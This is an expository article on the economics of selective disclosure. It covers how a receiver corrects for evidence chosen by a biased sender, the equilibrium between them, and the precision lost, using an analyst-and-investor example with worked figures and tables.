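# How a receiver corrects for evidence picked by a biased sender, and what the selection costs in precision

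## What happens when a biased sender picks which true examples you see?

Selective disclosure means persuading people by choosing which true evidence to show them. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of a journalist choosing which stories about a candidate to run, a defence lawyer choosing which evidence to bring to court, and a firm choosing which features of its product to advertise. Economists study these situations with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose outcome depends on what other people decide. They mainly ask how much a receiver can still learn when he knows the evidence was selected.

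Suppose an investor is deciding how much money to put into a fund. The right amount depends on how fast the economy is growing, which a financial analyst can judge but he cannot. The analyst has 100 true economic figures, such as last quarter's job growth in each of 100 industries. She can show him only one, and he can check any figure she shows him. She wants him to buy, and she tells him that jobs in the timber industry grew by 4.5 per cent. What should he now believe about the economy?

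### State, examples and preferences

The investor wants to know the *state*, written θ, which here is the growth rate of the whole economy and in a medical case might be the true effect of a treatment. Each of the analyst's figures is an *example*, a true and checkable piece of evidence equal to the state plus random noise: xᵢ = θ + εᵢ. (Some papers say "anecdote", "signal" or "observation".) A noisy example is still accurate. Timber jobs really did grow by 4.5 per cent, but that figure is an imperfect guide to the whole economy because timber had a better quarter than most industries. If the economy grew by 2 per cent, the noise in that example is 2.5 percentage points. Many models use bell-curve noise, so examples fall above and below the state equally often and are more often close to it than far from it. They also treat the examples as independent, so that once the state is fixed, the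 noise in one industry's figure doesn't help predict the noise in another's.

The analyst is the *sender*, who holds the evidence and chooses what to show. The investor is the *receiver*, who sees the selection and acts on it. The *pool size* n is the number of examples the sender holds, and k is the number the receiver sees. In this example, n = 100 and k = 1.

The investor's and the analyst's interests partly conflict. Suppose the investor would ideally put in $1,000 for each point of growth, and the analyst would have him put in $1,000 more than that. At 2 per cent growth, he would like to have invested $2,000, and she would like him to have invested $3,000. The distance between their ideal actions is the *preference gap* Δ, and it is the same in every state. *Communicating with Anecdotes* (Haghtalab, Immorlica and colleagues, 2022) uses this kind of gap and illustrates its model with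 such an investor. Its sender wants the investment to rise and fall with the economy, but from a higher base, so she has reason both to inform the receiver and to push him to invest more. Farina and colleagues study a sender who wants the highest possible action regardless of the state, and who behaves much like an analyst with a very large Δ.

Each party's loss is the square of the distance between the action and that party's ideal, so a distance of one unit gives a loss of 1, two units a loss of 4, and three units a loss of 9. The receiver therefore does best by acting on the probability-weighted average of the values he considers possible. The analyst also wants to avoid large errors, because an investor who badly misreads the economy will usually end up far from her ideal as well as his own.

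To choose among her 100 figures the analyst needs a rule. In the rule that Haghtalab and colleagues study most closely, she first forms her best estimate of the state from everything she holds, which with bell-curve noise and no other knowledge is simply the average of the figures. She then moves some distance away from that estimate and shows the example nearest to the point she has reached. The distance is the *target offset* r. With r = 0 she shows the *representative example*, the one closest to her best estimate. With a very large r she shows the highest figure in the pool, which is *extreme selection*. (A sender who wanted a lower action would show the lowest.)

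The *selection shift* β is the average distance between the example shown and the state, and it need not equal the offset r. Suppose the noise has a typical size of one percentage point, and the analyst aims 10 points above her estimate of 2 per cent. No industry grew by 12 per cent, so she shows the highest figure she has. The highest of 100 such figures is on average about 2.5 points above the state, so her r is 10 but her β is about 2.5.

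### Slant and scatter

"Bias" has two meanings here. A biased sender has different preferences from the receiver, while a biased estimate is too high or too low on average. The second, statistical meaning is the one that matters for what the investor can recover.

Suppose true growth is 2 per cent and a method of estimating it gives 3 half the time and 5 the other half. The errors are 1 and 3, so the average squared error is (1 + 9)/2 = 5. The estimates average 4, which is 2 too high, and the square of this bias contributes 4 to the total. The other 1 comes from the *variance*, the average squared distance of the estimates from their own mean. The inverse of the variance is called the *precision*. For any estimate, the average squared error equals the square of the bias plus the variance.

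Someone who knows that the method runs 2 points high can subtract 2 every time. The estimates become 1 and 3, the bias is gone, and the average squared error falls from 5 to 1. An error of 1 remains because subtracting the same number from both estimates can't bring them closer together.

The same thing happens to the investor. Suppose the noise is one point and he knows that the analyst always shows the highest of 100 figures. That figure is on average about 2.5 points above the state, so he reads 4.5 per cent as 2 per cent. Subtracting the expected selection shift in this way is *debiasing*, and it makes his estimate right on average. But he cannot know whether this quarter's highest figure was unusually high or unusually low, which leaves him with a typical error of about 0.4 points. If the analyst had shown the representative example, the investor's typical error would have been about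 0.1 points.

An investor who knows the analyst's slant can subtract it, but he can't remove the scatter that remains. The analyst's selection therefore makes the investor's estimate less precise even though it doesn't fool him. *Persuading with Anecdotes* (Haghtalab, Immorlica and colleagues, 2021), which presents an earlier version of their model, attributes this loss to thin tails. Examples are dense near the state and sparse at the extremes, so an extreme example gives a less precise estimate of the state. The size of the loss depends on the pool of examples and the shape of the noise. The general term for what the investor loses is *informativeness*, meaning how well the receiver can match his action to the state after seeing the message.

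### Beliefs and equilibrium

The investor updates his beliefs about the state using Bayes' rule, the formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence. He starts with a probability for each state and shifts towards the states in which the evidence is more likely. When a sender has picked the evidence, he has to ask how likely the sender would be to show him this figure in each state. That can be very different from the chance that such a figure exists or would turn up at random.

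Suppose each figure is either "up" or "down", with 70 per cent of figures up in a boom and 30 per cent up in a slump, and the investor starts out thinking boom and slump equally likely. One up figure picked at random raises his belief in a boom to 70 per cent. Now suppose the analyst holds two figures and shows an up whenever she has one. She can do so 91 per cent of the time in a boom and 51 per cent of the time in a slump, so the same up figure should raise his belief only to about 64 per cent. If she holds 100 figures, she will almost always have an up to show in both a boom and a slump, so his belief should stay at about 50 per cent. Figures that vary in size remain more informative under heavy selection, because the highest of 100 growth rates tends to be higher in a boom than in a slump.

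For simplicity, Haghtalab and colleagues assume that the investor has no prior idea of the state, so only the example moves his estimate. They also assume that he knows the pool size, the shape of the noise and the preference gap. In practice he often knows none of these exactly, least of all the pool size.

The investor's correction depends on what he thinks the analyst's rule is, and her best rule depends on how he will correct. An *equilibrium* is a pair of strategies in which each side does the best it can given what the other does, and the receiver's beliefs follow from the strategy the sender actually uses. This definition requires strategies and beliefs to be consistent, but it can predict behavior poorly. Farrell and Rabin (1996) point out in *Cheap Talk* that a listener who ignores every word and a speaker who therefore talks nonsense are also in equilibrium, although people who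 share a language and have reason to cooperate do not behave like that.

Equilibrium reasoning assumes that the analyst chooses what to report after seeing her figures. Some senders can do better by fixing their selection rule in advance and being held to it, an ability that game theorists call *commitment*. A newspaper may have this ability if its readers would cancel their subscriptions on discovering a slant. Commitment matters a great deal because a sender without it is free to pick a slightly better-looking figure each time, and the receiver knows this.

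### Three kinds of sender

Not every interested party works under the analyst's constraints, and the theory's results differ greatly depending on what the sender can do.

The analyst's claim that growth is 5 per cent would be *cheap talk* if she could make it without expense or penalty, it committed her to nothing, and the investor could not check it. Cheap talk can still be informative. Farrell and Rabin give the example of a job applicant who would be miserable in a job beyond her ability and so has every reason to describe herself truthfully. When the sender's and receiver's interests differ somewhat, vague statements can be credible even though exact ones cannot.

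Other senders cannot lie but can hide evidence. Suppose each seller has a certificate grading her quality from 1 to 10, which she can show or hide, and buyers have time to read whatever she shows. A seller with a 10 will show it. Buyers then know that a seller who shows nothing has at most a 9, which lowers their opinion of all the silent sellers, so a seller with a 9 gains by showing hers. The same reasoning applies down the scale until only the worst sellers stay silent. Economists call this unraveling. However, Farina and colleagues cite field studies of food labels and restaurant hygiene grades, as well as laboratory work, in which people with bad news withheld it more often than the theory predicts.

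The analyst belongs to neither group, because whatever she shows must be true but she can show only a small part of what she has. The argument about certificates doesn't help the investor here, because it depends on reading silence as an admission, and she would have had to leave out 99 figures in any case. Farina and colleagues distinguish concealing from selecting by comparing the pool size, n, with the number of items the sender may show, k. When n = k she can only conceal, but when n is much larger than k she can select, and she will seldom need to conceal because she will nearly always have something favourable to show.

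Limits of this sort are common. Journalists have only so many columns or minutes of airtime, advertising space costs money, and college admissions offices cap the number of recommendation letters. Sometimes the limit is the receiver's attention, or how much evidence someone can check.

Real senders can also fall between these types. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, treats free lying and impossible lying as two ends of a scale, with most people somewhere in the middle. For example, a taxpayer may face a random audit, a manager has to spend effort to doctor the accounts, and many people dislike lying. In his model, senders exaggerate and receivers allow for it, but senders keep exaggerating because one who stopped would seem worse than she is.

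### Where the theory comes from

The formal study of the analyst's problem goes back to Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981). In his model, a salesman has n pieces of data about his product and can conceal any of them but cannot misreport one. If the buyer can tell when the salesman is holding something back, the salesman discloses everything. If the buyer can take in only k of the n pieces, there is an equilibrium in which the salesman reports the k most favourable and the buyer assumes that everything unseen is no better than the worst piece he has seen. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, removed the evidence and founded the theory of cheap talk. Their sender in effect reports only a range in which her information lies, and the receiver learns more when the two parties' preferences are closer. Fishman and Hagerty (1990), in *The Optimal Amount of Discretion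 to Allow in Disclosure*, studied senders who can prove some but not all of what they know, and found that rules limiting their choice of what to disclose can make disclosure more informative. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021), in *Strategic Sample Selection*, asked whether the highest few results from a large pool are more or less useful than the same number of random ones, as when an exam candidate chooses which questions to answer or a researcher gives a new treatment to the healthiest patients. They found that this depends on the shape of the noise distribution. In the same year, Haghtalab and colleagues released the first version of their model, in which the sender shares a single example and is biased but also cares about the truth. Farina and colleagues have since tested Milgrom's model in the laboratory, varying n and k.

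## How does a rational receiver correct for the selection?

In the simplest case the investor needs only the selection shift β. He subtracts β from the figure the analyst shows him, adjusts for any preference of his own, and acts on the result. Haghtalab and colleagues prove that no other response to the figure gives him a smaller average loss, provided that he starts with no idea of the state and that the analyst's rule moves with the data. If either condition fails, he has to use Bayes' rule, and the right correction may not be a constant.

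### Rules that move with the data

A selection rule is *translation invariant* if adding the same amount to every example in the pool adds that amount to the example the sender shows. Suppose the analyst holds the figures 1, 2 and 4 and shows the highest, 4. If every industry had grown by 5 points more, she would hold 6, 7 and 9 and show 9. Showing the lowest figure, the median, or the figure nearest to her best estimate plus a fixed offset r is also translation invariant.

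If an analyst always shows the figure closest to 4 per cent, the investor can't correct for the selection by adding or subtracting a fixed amount. With 100 figures to choose from, she will nearly always have one close to 4, whether the economy grew by 2, 4 or 5 per cent. Her figure will be about 2 points too high if growth was 2 per cent, about right if it was 4, and about a point too low if it was 5. The investor also learns very little from it, because he sees roughly the same figure every time.

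The gap between the example shown, x, and the state, θ, is e = x − θ. Under a translation-invariant rule, this gap has the same distribution whatever the state is. For example, its average is β in both a boom and a slump, and it varies around β by the same amount in each.

### Why he subtracts β

An investor with a *diffuse prior* starts with no idea of the state, so every growth rate is equally plausible to him. He then can't tell from the figure x whether the gap e is unusually large or small this quarter, and e is still β on average. Since the state is x − e, his best estimate of it is x − β, the same subtraction that turned 4.5 per cent into 2.

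Their receiver may also have a preference of his own, which we can call m. A cautious investor who always wants to invest as though growth were half a point lower has m = −0.5. (The investor in the opening example has m = 0.) His ideal action is θ + m, the analyst's is θ + m + Δ, and his loss from taking action a is (a − θ − m)². To find the best a, split the distance inside the brackets into two parts:

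a − θ − m = d + u, where d = a − m − (x − β) and u = (x − β) − θ

Here d is how far he departs from the debiased example plus his own preference, and u is the error that the debiased example still contains. Squaring the sum gives d² + u² + 2du. Once he has seen x and chosen a, d is a fixed number, while u is zero on average because x − β is his best estimate of θ. The term 2du therefore averages out, which leaves

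average loss = d² + average of u²

The receiver can't affect u, so his best action is a = x − β + m, which makes d zero.

The remaining term is the average of u². Since u equals e − β, this is the average squared distance of the gap from its own mean, which is the variance V of the example shown. The receiver's loss after a proper correction is exactly V, and β, m and Δ don't appear in it. An analyst whose figures run 10 points high with a variance of 0.1 is more useful to him than one whose figures are right on average with a variance of 1. An analyst's aims hurt the receiver only if they lead her to pick examples with a higher variance. Di Tillio and colleagues use the same fact when they let the pool grow without limit. The highest example drifts further from the state, the receiver adjusts for the drift without any loss, and his eventual payoff depends on what happens to the variance.

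### The likelihood of the highest of n examples

Most investors have some idea of how fast the economy is growing, so they need Bayes' rule. The rule uses the *likelihood*, which is how probable the figure shown would be in each state of the economy.

Let f(z) be the probability density of the noise at z, roughly how often a single example lands at a distance z from the state, and let F(z) be the probability that the noise is z or less. If the analyst had picked a figure at random, the likelihood of seeing x in state θ would be f(x − θ). If she always shows the highest of n figures, it is

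n · F(x − θ)ⁿ⁻¹ · f(x − θ)

Max Grossmann derives this formula from the fact that the highest of n draws falls below a given value only if every draw does. If the draws are independent, the probability of this is Fⁿ, and differentiating it gives the density of the highest draw.

The factor f(x − θ) is the density of one figure at x, F(x − θ)ⁿ⁻¹ is the probability that the other n − 1 figures all fall below x, and n is the number of figures that could be the highest. Since n is the same in every state, it cancels when the investor compares states, so the whole correction comes from F(x − θ)ⁿ⁻¹.

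This factor lowers the probability of high states. If the economy were booming, the analyst would almost certainly have had a better figure to show than a modest one. Suppose the noise is normal (bell-curve) with variance 1 and the investor sees a figure of 2. If it were a random draw, it would be about 7 times as likely in a state of 2 as in a state of 0. Now suppose it is the highest of 10 figures. In a state of 0, the other nine all fall below 2 about 81 per cent of the time. In a state of 2, each has an even chance of falling below 2, so all nine do so about once in 512 times. The figure is now about 56 times as likely in a state of 0 as in a state of 2, so an investor who knows how the analyst chose it should treat it as strong evidence against the higher state.

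The formula extends to a sender who shows her k best examples. In the notation used here, Di Tillio and colleagues give the likelihood as

[n! / (n − k)!] · F(xₖ − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ · f(x₁ − θ) · … · f(xₖ − θ)

where x₁ is the highest example shown and xₖ the lowest. The factorials count the ways the examples could have filled the top k places, and they cancel like the n above. Only the lowest example shown appears inside F, because all the receiver knows about the n − k examples he can't see is that they are no higher than xₖ. Milgrom's buyer makes the same assumption about whatever the salesman left out. When k = n, the F factor disappears, and a receiver who sees the whole pool has nothing to correct.

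### A worked example

Take normal noise with variance 1, and an analyst who shows the highest of 10 figures. To get β, weight every possible value of the noise by its density as the highest of 10 and add them up:

β = n ∫ z · F(z)ⁿ⁻¹ · f(z) dz

Cook (2022), in *Order statistics for normal distributions*, gives this integral for a draw of any rank and evaluates it numerically. For n = 10 it comes to about 1.54. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* fits a simple formula to the standard deviation of the highest normal draw. At n = 10 the formula gives about 0.586, so the variance V, which is the square of that, is about 0.34.

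With a diffuse prior, an investor who sees a 2 estimates the state at 2 − 1.54 = 0.46, and his average squared error is 0.34.

Suppose the receiver also has a prior. He measures growth in points above or below its usual rate, and he knows from experience that the state follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. If the highest figure is 2, growth may be above its usual rate, or one industry may have had an exceptional quarter. Because states far from zero are rare, he should lean somewhat towards the exceptional quarter and pull his estimate back towards zero. Statisticians call this *shrinkage*.

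Debiasing the figure and then shrinking it gives the best linear estimate. The weight on the debiased figure is the prior variance divided by the sum of the prior variance and V, which is 1/(1 + 0.34), or about 0.74. The estimate is 0.74 × 0.46, or about 0.34. (V is also 0.34 by coincidence.) The full calculation with Bayes' rule gives about 0.36. The two estimates differ because the highest of 10 normal draws strays further above its mean than below it, and a linear estimate can't account for that.

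By the same arithmetic, an above-average figure can lower the investor's estimate. If the analyst's best figure is 1.2, the debiased value is −0.34 and the estimate is about −0.25. The industry she chose did better than usual, but the best of ten ordinary industries would normally do even better, so the economy is probably growing more slowly than usual.

### What a receiver loses by not correcting

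In *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026), the sender can run extra experiments in private and disclose whichever outcomes she likes. What the receiver should believe can therefore differ from his *naive belief*, which depends only on the disclosed results and not on her strategy.

The split used earlier gives the cost of naivety. An investor with a diffuse prior who takes the figure at face value acts on x + m rather than x − β + m. His d is then β, and his average loss is V + β². With the highest of 10 figures that is 0.34 + 2.37 = 2.71, about eight times the loss of an investor who corrects. The gap widens as the pool grows:

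| Pool size n | Selection shift β | Loss if he subtracts β | Loss if he does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.34 | 2.71 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.18 | 6.47 |

The naive investor is no worse off when the analyst's pool grows from one figure to two. With symmetric noise, the higher and lower of two figures are equally far off on average, so on average each is as far off as a figure picked at random. Beyond two, his losses grow with each added figure.

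A prior only partly protects the naive investor. Suppose the pool has 10 figures, and he has the bell-curve prior from the worked example but treats the analyst's figure as a random draw. He would give it a weight of one half and read a 2 as 1, when the right answer is about 0.36. His average squared error would be 0.93, compared with 1 if he ignored the analyst and always guessed zero, and about 0.26 if he debiased the figure and shrank it properly. He therefore gains almost nothing from the analyst's evidence, and once the pool reaches 13 figures, he would do better to ignore it.

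Naivety also leads to bad decisions when the choice is between yes and no. Suppose a regulator sees one trial result for a treatment and wants to approve a useless treatment no more than 5 per cent of the time. If the noise is normal with variance 1 and the result is a random draw, she should approve when it is above 1.64. If the company instead ran 10 trials and showed her the best, she will approve a useless treatment about 40 per cent of the time if she keeps that threshold, because each trial had a 5 per cent chance of exceeding it. To get back to 5 per cent, she has to raise the threshold to about 2.57. Di Tillio and colleagues compare random and selected evidence by adjusting the threshold so that the rate of false approvals is the same under both.

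The regulator raises her threshold by about 0.92, well short of the β of 1.54. Her error rate depends on the upper tail of the results, and the highest of 10 draws varies less than a single draw, so its upper tail lies closer to its mean. Subtracting β is the right correction for estimating a quantity under squared loss, but another kind of decision can need a different correction even though the likelihood is the same.

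### What he has to know

If the investor subtracts b when the true shift is β, his average loss under a diffuse prior is V + (β − b)². The mistake adds the square of its size to his loss, so the added loss is small for small mistakes but grows quickly as they get larger. To get β right, he needs to know the pool size, the distribution of the noise, and the analyst's aims.

In the model of *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* the receiver never sees how many extra experiments the sender ran, and an investor who has to guess the pool size can go badly wrong. Suppose he believes the analyst had 10 figures when she had 100. He subtracts 1.54 when he should subtract 2.51, and his loss is about 1.12, which is worse than the loss of 1 he would have had from a single random figure. (An investor who knows that he doesn't know n has a different problem, since the figure he sees is then also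 a clue to the size of the pool.)

The receiver also needs to know the size and shape of the noise. β grows in proportion to the noise, so if industries typically differ from the whole economy by two points rather than one, the highest of 10 is on average 3.08 points too high. If the noise has the same variance of 1 but follows an exponential distribution, which has a long upper tail and no lower one, the highest of 10 lies on average about 1.93 above the state rather than 1.54. The noise may also be correlated across industries. If half of its variance comes from something that hits every industry equally, such as a flaw in how the statistics office adjusts for the season, choosing among industries can exploit only the other half, so β falls to about 1.09. V rises to about 0.67 because the best industry's figure still contains the shared error.

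If true growth becomes known later, the investor can use the average gap between the analyst's past figures and the truth as his β. With ten past quarters, his loss would rise only from 0.34 to about 0.38, and he wouldn't have to know n or the noise. But the method works only while her rule and her pool stay the same, and for many questions the truth never becomes known.

The direction and size of the correction depend on the analyst's aims. If she wants the investor to sell, she shows the lowest of her 10 figures, and he should add 1.54. If he wrongly thinks she wants him to buy, he will subtract 1.54 instead, and his estimate will be 3.08 points too low on average, with a loss of about 9.8. Her aims alone don't determine β, because unless Δ is very large she may not show the most extreme figure, and which figure she shows depends on the correction she expects him to make.

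## Why does the sender keep picking extremes if the receiver corrects for it?

The investor can't see the analyst's other 99 figures, so he subtracts the slant he expects from her whether or not she has slanted this particular figure. If she showed a less extreme figure, he would invest less. She therefore keeps showing the extreme one, even though his correction means it no longer raises his investment on average.

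In the opening example, with growth at 2 per cent and Δ at 1, the sender would like the receiver to invest as though growth were 3 per cent. He expects her to show him the highest of 100 figures, so he subtracts 2.5 points from whatever she shows. If she shows him timber's 4.5 per cent, he estimates growth at 2 per cent, one point below what she wants. If she shows him a representative 2 per cent, he estimates growth at −0.5 per cent, 3.5 points below what she wants. The representative figure would mislead him into underestimating growth, when she wants him to overestimate it.

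### Her best reply

Call the amount he subtracts b. When she shows x, he takes the action x − b + m, where m is his own preference, and her ideal action is θ + m + Δ. Her loss is the square of the difference:

(x − b − θ − Δ)²

His preference m has cancelled out, so only the gap between the two of them matters. She would make this loss zero by showing a figure of exactly θ + b + Δ. Two things stop her. She may not know θ, so she has to use her best estimate of it, and the error in that estimate adds the same amount to her expected loss whichever figure she shows. She also can't invent a figure, so she has to take the nearest one she has. Her best choice is therefore the example closest to her estimate plus an offset of

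r = b + Δ

The b in this offset cancels the receiver's correction, and the Δ moves him from his ideal action to the sender's. Haghtalab and colleagues prove that no other selection rule, however complicated, does better for the sender against a receiver who subtracts a fixed amount. The sender's rule is also translation invariant, so subtracting a fixed amount is the receiver's best response to it. Each strategy can therefore be a best response to the other, provided he subtracts the right amount.

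### The chase

If the investor begins by trusting the analyst to show representative figures, he subtracts nothing, and she aims one point above the state. When he works out that her figures run a point high and subtracts 1, she aims two points above. The table shows how this continues for a pool of 100 figures with normal noise and Δ = 1. For simplicity, it assumes that she knows the state from her own research, which she can't show him.

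| He subtracts (b) | She aims at (r = b + Δ) | Average shift of the figure she shows (β) | Shortfall (r − β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.97 | 0.03 |
| 1.97 | 2.97 | 2.48 | 0.49 |
| 2.48 | 3.48 | 2.51 | 0.97 |
| 2.51 | 3.51 | 2.51 | 1.00 |

In the first two rows she hits her target almost exactly, because figures one or two points above the state are fairly common. Around three points above, they are so rare that she often has to settle for something lower. In the last row she almost never has a figure at her target, so she nearly always shows her highest one. He already subtracts 2.51, which is the right correction for this behavior, so neither of them has a reason to change.

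The chase ends when the amount he subtracts equals the average shift her target actually produces, that is, when b = β. Putting this into r = b + Δ gives

r − β = Δ

The left-hand side is the shortfall, the average distance by which the figure shown misses her target. Haghtalab and colleagues prove that the shortfall equals the preference gap in every equilibrium of this kind, and that every target for which the two are equal gives an equilibrium. The analyst and the investor can each work out where the rounds in the table lead without playing them out. The equilibrium is the only row in which his expectation and her behaviour agree.

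The loss of precision doesn't restrain her earlier because, although she dislikes scatter as much as he does, a little more slant adds very little scatter compared with what she gains. In the first row, if she slants by 0.1 when he expects no slant, the squared distance between his average action and her ideal falls from 1 to 0.81, while the variance of her figure rises by about three millionths. In the earlier version of their model, Haghtalab and colleagues explain this by comparing orders of magnitude. When she slants a little more than he expects, her gain is proportional to the extra slant, and the offsetting loss is proportional to its square. So whenever his correction is right, she benefits from slanting slightly more, unless that makes the figure noticeably noisier.

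Their results also show how fast noise must rise to stop the sender from picking more extreme figures. Each extra unit of selection shift must add 2Δ to the variance of the figure shown. With Δ = 1, the variance rises that fast only far out in the tail, where figures are scarce. If it never does, she ends up showing the highest figure every time. Haghtalab and colleagues call the result *partial unraveling*. The sellers with certificates kept disclosing until nearly everything was out, whereas here the slant grows until few more extreme figures are left.

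### Why there is always a place to stop

Haghtalab and colleagues show that the sender and receiver don't keep adjusting to each other forever, and that the shortfall doesn't skip past Δ without ever equalling it. Both results hold for every pool size and every gap, as long as the average size of the noise is finite.

Their proof follows the shortfall as the target moves from far below the state to far above it. If the analyst aims very high, the best she can do is show her highest figure. On average, that figure exceeds the state by at most n times the average size of the noise, so raising the target further raises the shortfall by the same amount, without limit. If she aims very low, the shortfall becomes as negative as one likes. Somewhere in between, it must pass from below Δ to above Δ.

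This could still fail if the shortfall r − β jumped past Δ. When her target lies exactly halfway between two figures, raising it slightly makes her switch from the lower figure to the higher one. The average shift β can then jump up, which makes the shortfall jump down, but the shortfall never jumps up. It therefore can't skip Δ as it rises, so it must equal Δ for at least one target, and that target gives an equilibrium.

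The argument doesn't show that there is only one such target. Haghtalab and colleagues say the solution is unique when the noise is symmetric and strictly single-peaked, meaning that examples become steadily rarer in both directions away from the state. The next example shows that this isn't always true.

### When the two sides want the same thing

If Δ = 0, the condition becomes r = β, so the figure she shows must on average equal her target. With symmetric noise, this is true when she aims at her best estimate, because figures above and below it are equally common and her misses cancel. She shows the representative example, he takes it at face value, and neither has a reason to change.

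Showing the most representative figure isn't always the best equilibrium for a sender and receiver with identical aims. If she has two figures and nothing else to go on, her best estimate is their midpoint, so both are equally representative. If she picks one by tossing a coin, he gets a random draw, which has a variance of 1 with standard normal noise. If she always shows the higher one, he can subtract 0.56, and the variance falls to 0.68. Haghtalab and colleagues prove that with two examples and symmetric noise, always showing the higher (or always the lower) gives the smallest loss of any translation-invariant rule. It is also an equilibrium. When he subtracts 0.56, she does best by showing the figure closest to 0.56 above the midpoint, which is always the higher one, and his correction is right because the higher figure is on average 0.56 above the state. There are therefore at least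 three equilibria with two figures: the higher figure, the lower figure and the coin toss. With large pools and noise such as the normal, showing the most representative figure is the sensible choice.

A small disagreement between the sender and receiver is enough to support a target far above the state. Each shortfall in the last column of the table is the disagreement, Δ, for which the target in that row would be an equilibrium. A Δ of 0.03, or $30 at $1,000 for each point of growth, is enough to support a target two points above the state. A Δ of 0.1, or $100, supports a target about 2.3 points above it. The figures the sender shows are then about 2.2 points too high on average, compared with 2.5 for a sender who always shows the highest.

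### An exact case

A reader can check the equilibrium by hand if the noise is uniform, whereas normal noise requires numerical computation. Suppose the noise is equally likely to take any value from −1 to 1, so every figure is within one point of the state. The analyst has 99 figures and knows the state.

On average, 99 figures divide the range from −1 to 1 into 100 equal parts, each 0.02 wide. The highest figure is therefore on average 0.02 below the top of the range, or 0.98 above the state. If Δ is 0.02 and the investor subtracts 0.98, the analyst aims at 0.98 + 0.02 = 1.00 above the state, which is the top of the range. No figure lies above that point, so the nearest one is always the highest. Because she always shows the highest figure, he is right to subtract 0.98. The shortfall is 1.00 − 0.98 = 0.02, which equals the gap. A disagreement worth $20 on an investment of a couple of thousand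 dollars is thus enough to make her show her most extreme figure every time.

No lower target would do. If she aims at a point r between 0 and 1, the distance from her target to the top of the range is 1 − r. As long as she has a figure within that distance of the target, it is as likely to be above as below, and her misses cancel. She falls short on average only because she sometimes has no figure that close. The chance that all n figures miss the interval is rⁿ. When they do, they all lie below it, and the highest of them is on average 2r/(n + 1) below its lower edge. This gives

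r − β = rⁿ · [(1 − r) + 2r/(n + 1)]

With 99 figures and a target of 0.95, the chance that none is close enough is about six in a thousand, so the shortfall is only 0.0004. A sender would stay at that target only if her gap were that small. The next table gives the equilibrium for several gaps and the variance V of the figure shown, which equals the investor's loss.

| Preference gap (Δ) | Target offset (r) | Selection shift (β) | Variance (V) |
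|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00020 |
| 0.0004 | 0.95 | 0.950 | 0.00021 |
| 0.005 | 0.98 | 0.975 | 0.00030 |
| 0.011 | 0.99 | 0.979 | 0.00037 |
| 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.980 | 0.00039 |
| 1 | 1.98 | 0.980 | 0.00039 |

The variance of the highest figure is 4n/[(n + 1)²(n + 2)], and that of the figure nearest the state is 2/[(n + 1)(n + 2)]. The first is 2n/(n + 1) times the second, so unless the pool is small, the investor's loss is nearly double what it would be with a representative figure. His typical error rises from 0.014 to 0.020. Under other kinds of noise, his loss can be far more than double.

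An analyst with any gap of 0.02 or more shows the highest figure in her pool. A larger gap moves her target beyond the top of the range, but the highest figure is still the nearest to it. So an investor who sees that she always shows her highest figure learns very little about how much she disagrees with him, since the gap could be 0.02 or 1.

By the same reasoning, a second analyst who holds the same 99 figures but wants the investor to put in $20 less than he would choose always shows the lowest. The two analysts agree about the economy and differ by $40 on how much he should invest, yet the figures they show are on average 1.96 points apart, almost the whole width of the range. Someone who took the figures at face value would think the analysts disagreed completely about the facts.

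### Why larger pools produce more extreme senders

In the uniform case, the smallest gap that makes the analyst always show the highest figure is 2/(n + 1), which is the average distance between neighbouring figures. This is 0.2 with 9 figures, 0.02 with 99, and 0.002 with 999. An analyst with a gap of 0.05 would aim inside the range if she held 9 figures, but would always show the highest if she held 99.

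Something similar happens with other noise. Haghtalab and colleagues prove that when the noise is symmetric and single-peaked and Δ is fixed, a sender who wants a higher action moves towards always showing her highest figure as her pool grows without limit. As she collects more figures, more of them fall close to any fixed target, say two points above the state, and the shortfall there shrinks towards zero. Once the shortfall is smaller than Δ, she would rather aim further out than the investor expects, so that target can't be part of an equilibrium. This eventually rules out every fixed target, so the equilibrium target must keep moving outwards.

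A small pool limits the analyst because it often contains nothing close to what she would like to show. A large pool lets her match any slant she has in mind, but it doesn't directly help the investor, who still sees only one figure. Haghtalab and colleagues therefore say that the slant depends on how far apart the two sides' preferences are and how well informed the sender is. They describe communication by experts with many examples as polarised unless preferences align perfectly.

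The sender must also become extreme if the gap grows while the pool stays the same size. With symmetric, single-peaked noise and a positive Δ, the selection shift β is positive, so r = β + Δ is always larger than Δ. A sender with a gap of 5 therefore aims more than five points above her estimate. With 100 normal figures, her highest will almost always fall short of that target, so she reports the highest. Milgrom's salesman, who always reports his most favourable data, fits this large-gap case because he wants the highest price whatever the quality of his product.

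The gap also depends on how much the two sides care about the facts. In the earlier version, each side's ideal action is a weighted average of the state and a personal stance, with weight α on the state. The gap is then the difference between their stances multiplied by (1 − α)/α. If their stances differ by 1, the gap is 0.25 when both put a weight of 0.8 on the state, 1 at a weight of 0.5, and 4 at a weight of 0.2. Two people with the same difference of opinion can therefore select evidence more extremely on topics where the facts matter less to them.

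### What the attempt costs each side

If the investor subtracts b while the analyst's figures have an average shift of β and a variance of V, her average loss is

V + (β − b − Δ)²

The first part is the scatter in the figure she shows, which makes his action miss in both directions. Haghtalab and colleagues call it the *information loss*. The second part, the *persuasion temptation*, is the squared distance between his average action and her ideal. While b is fixed, she can shrink this part by making β larger than he expects, and it disappears when β reaches b + Δ. This gives her a reason to pick more extreme evidence in each round of the chase.

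In equilibrium b = β, so the second part is Δ². It arises only because she and the investor want different things, so she would lose the same Δ² if she showed him representative figures and he knew it, or if he could see her entire pool. Her slanting leaves this part unchanged but raises V. The investor's loss is V alone, so the extra scatter raises his loss too.

In the uniform case with a gap of 0.02, V is 0.00039 and Δ² is 0.0004, so the analyst's loss is 0.00079. If the investor expected representative figures and she supplied them, both would be better off. Her loss would fall to about 0.0006, and his would fall from 0.00039 to 0.0002. But if he expected representative figures, she could do better still by aiming 0.02 higher, which would remove Δ² and hardly change V. He knows this, so he doesn't expect representative figures.

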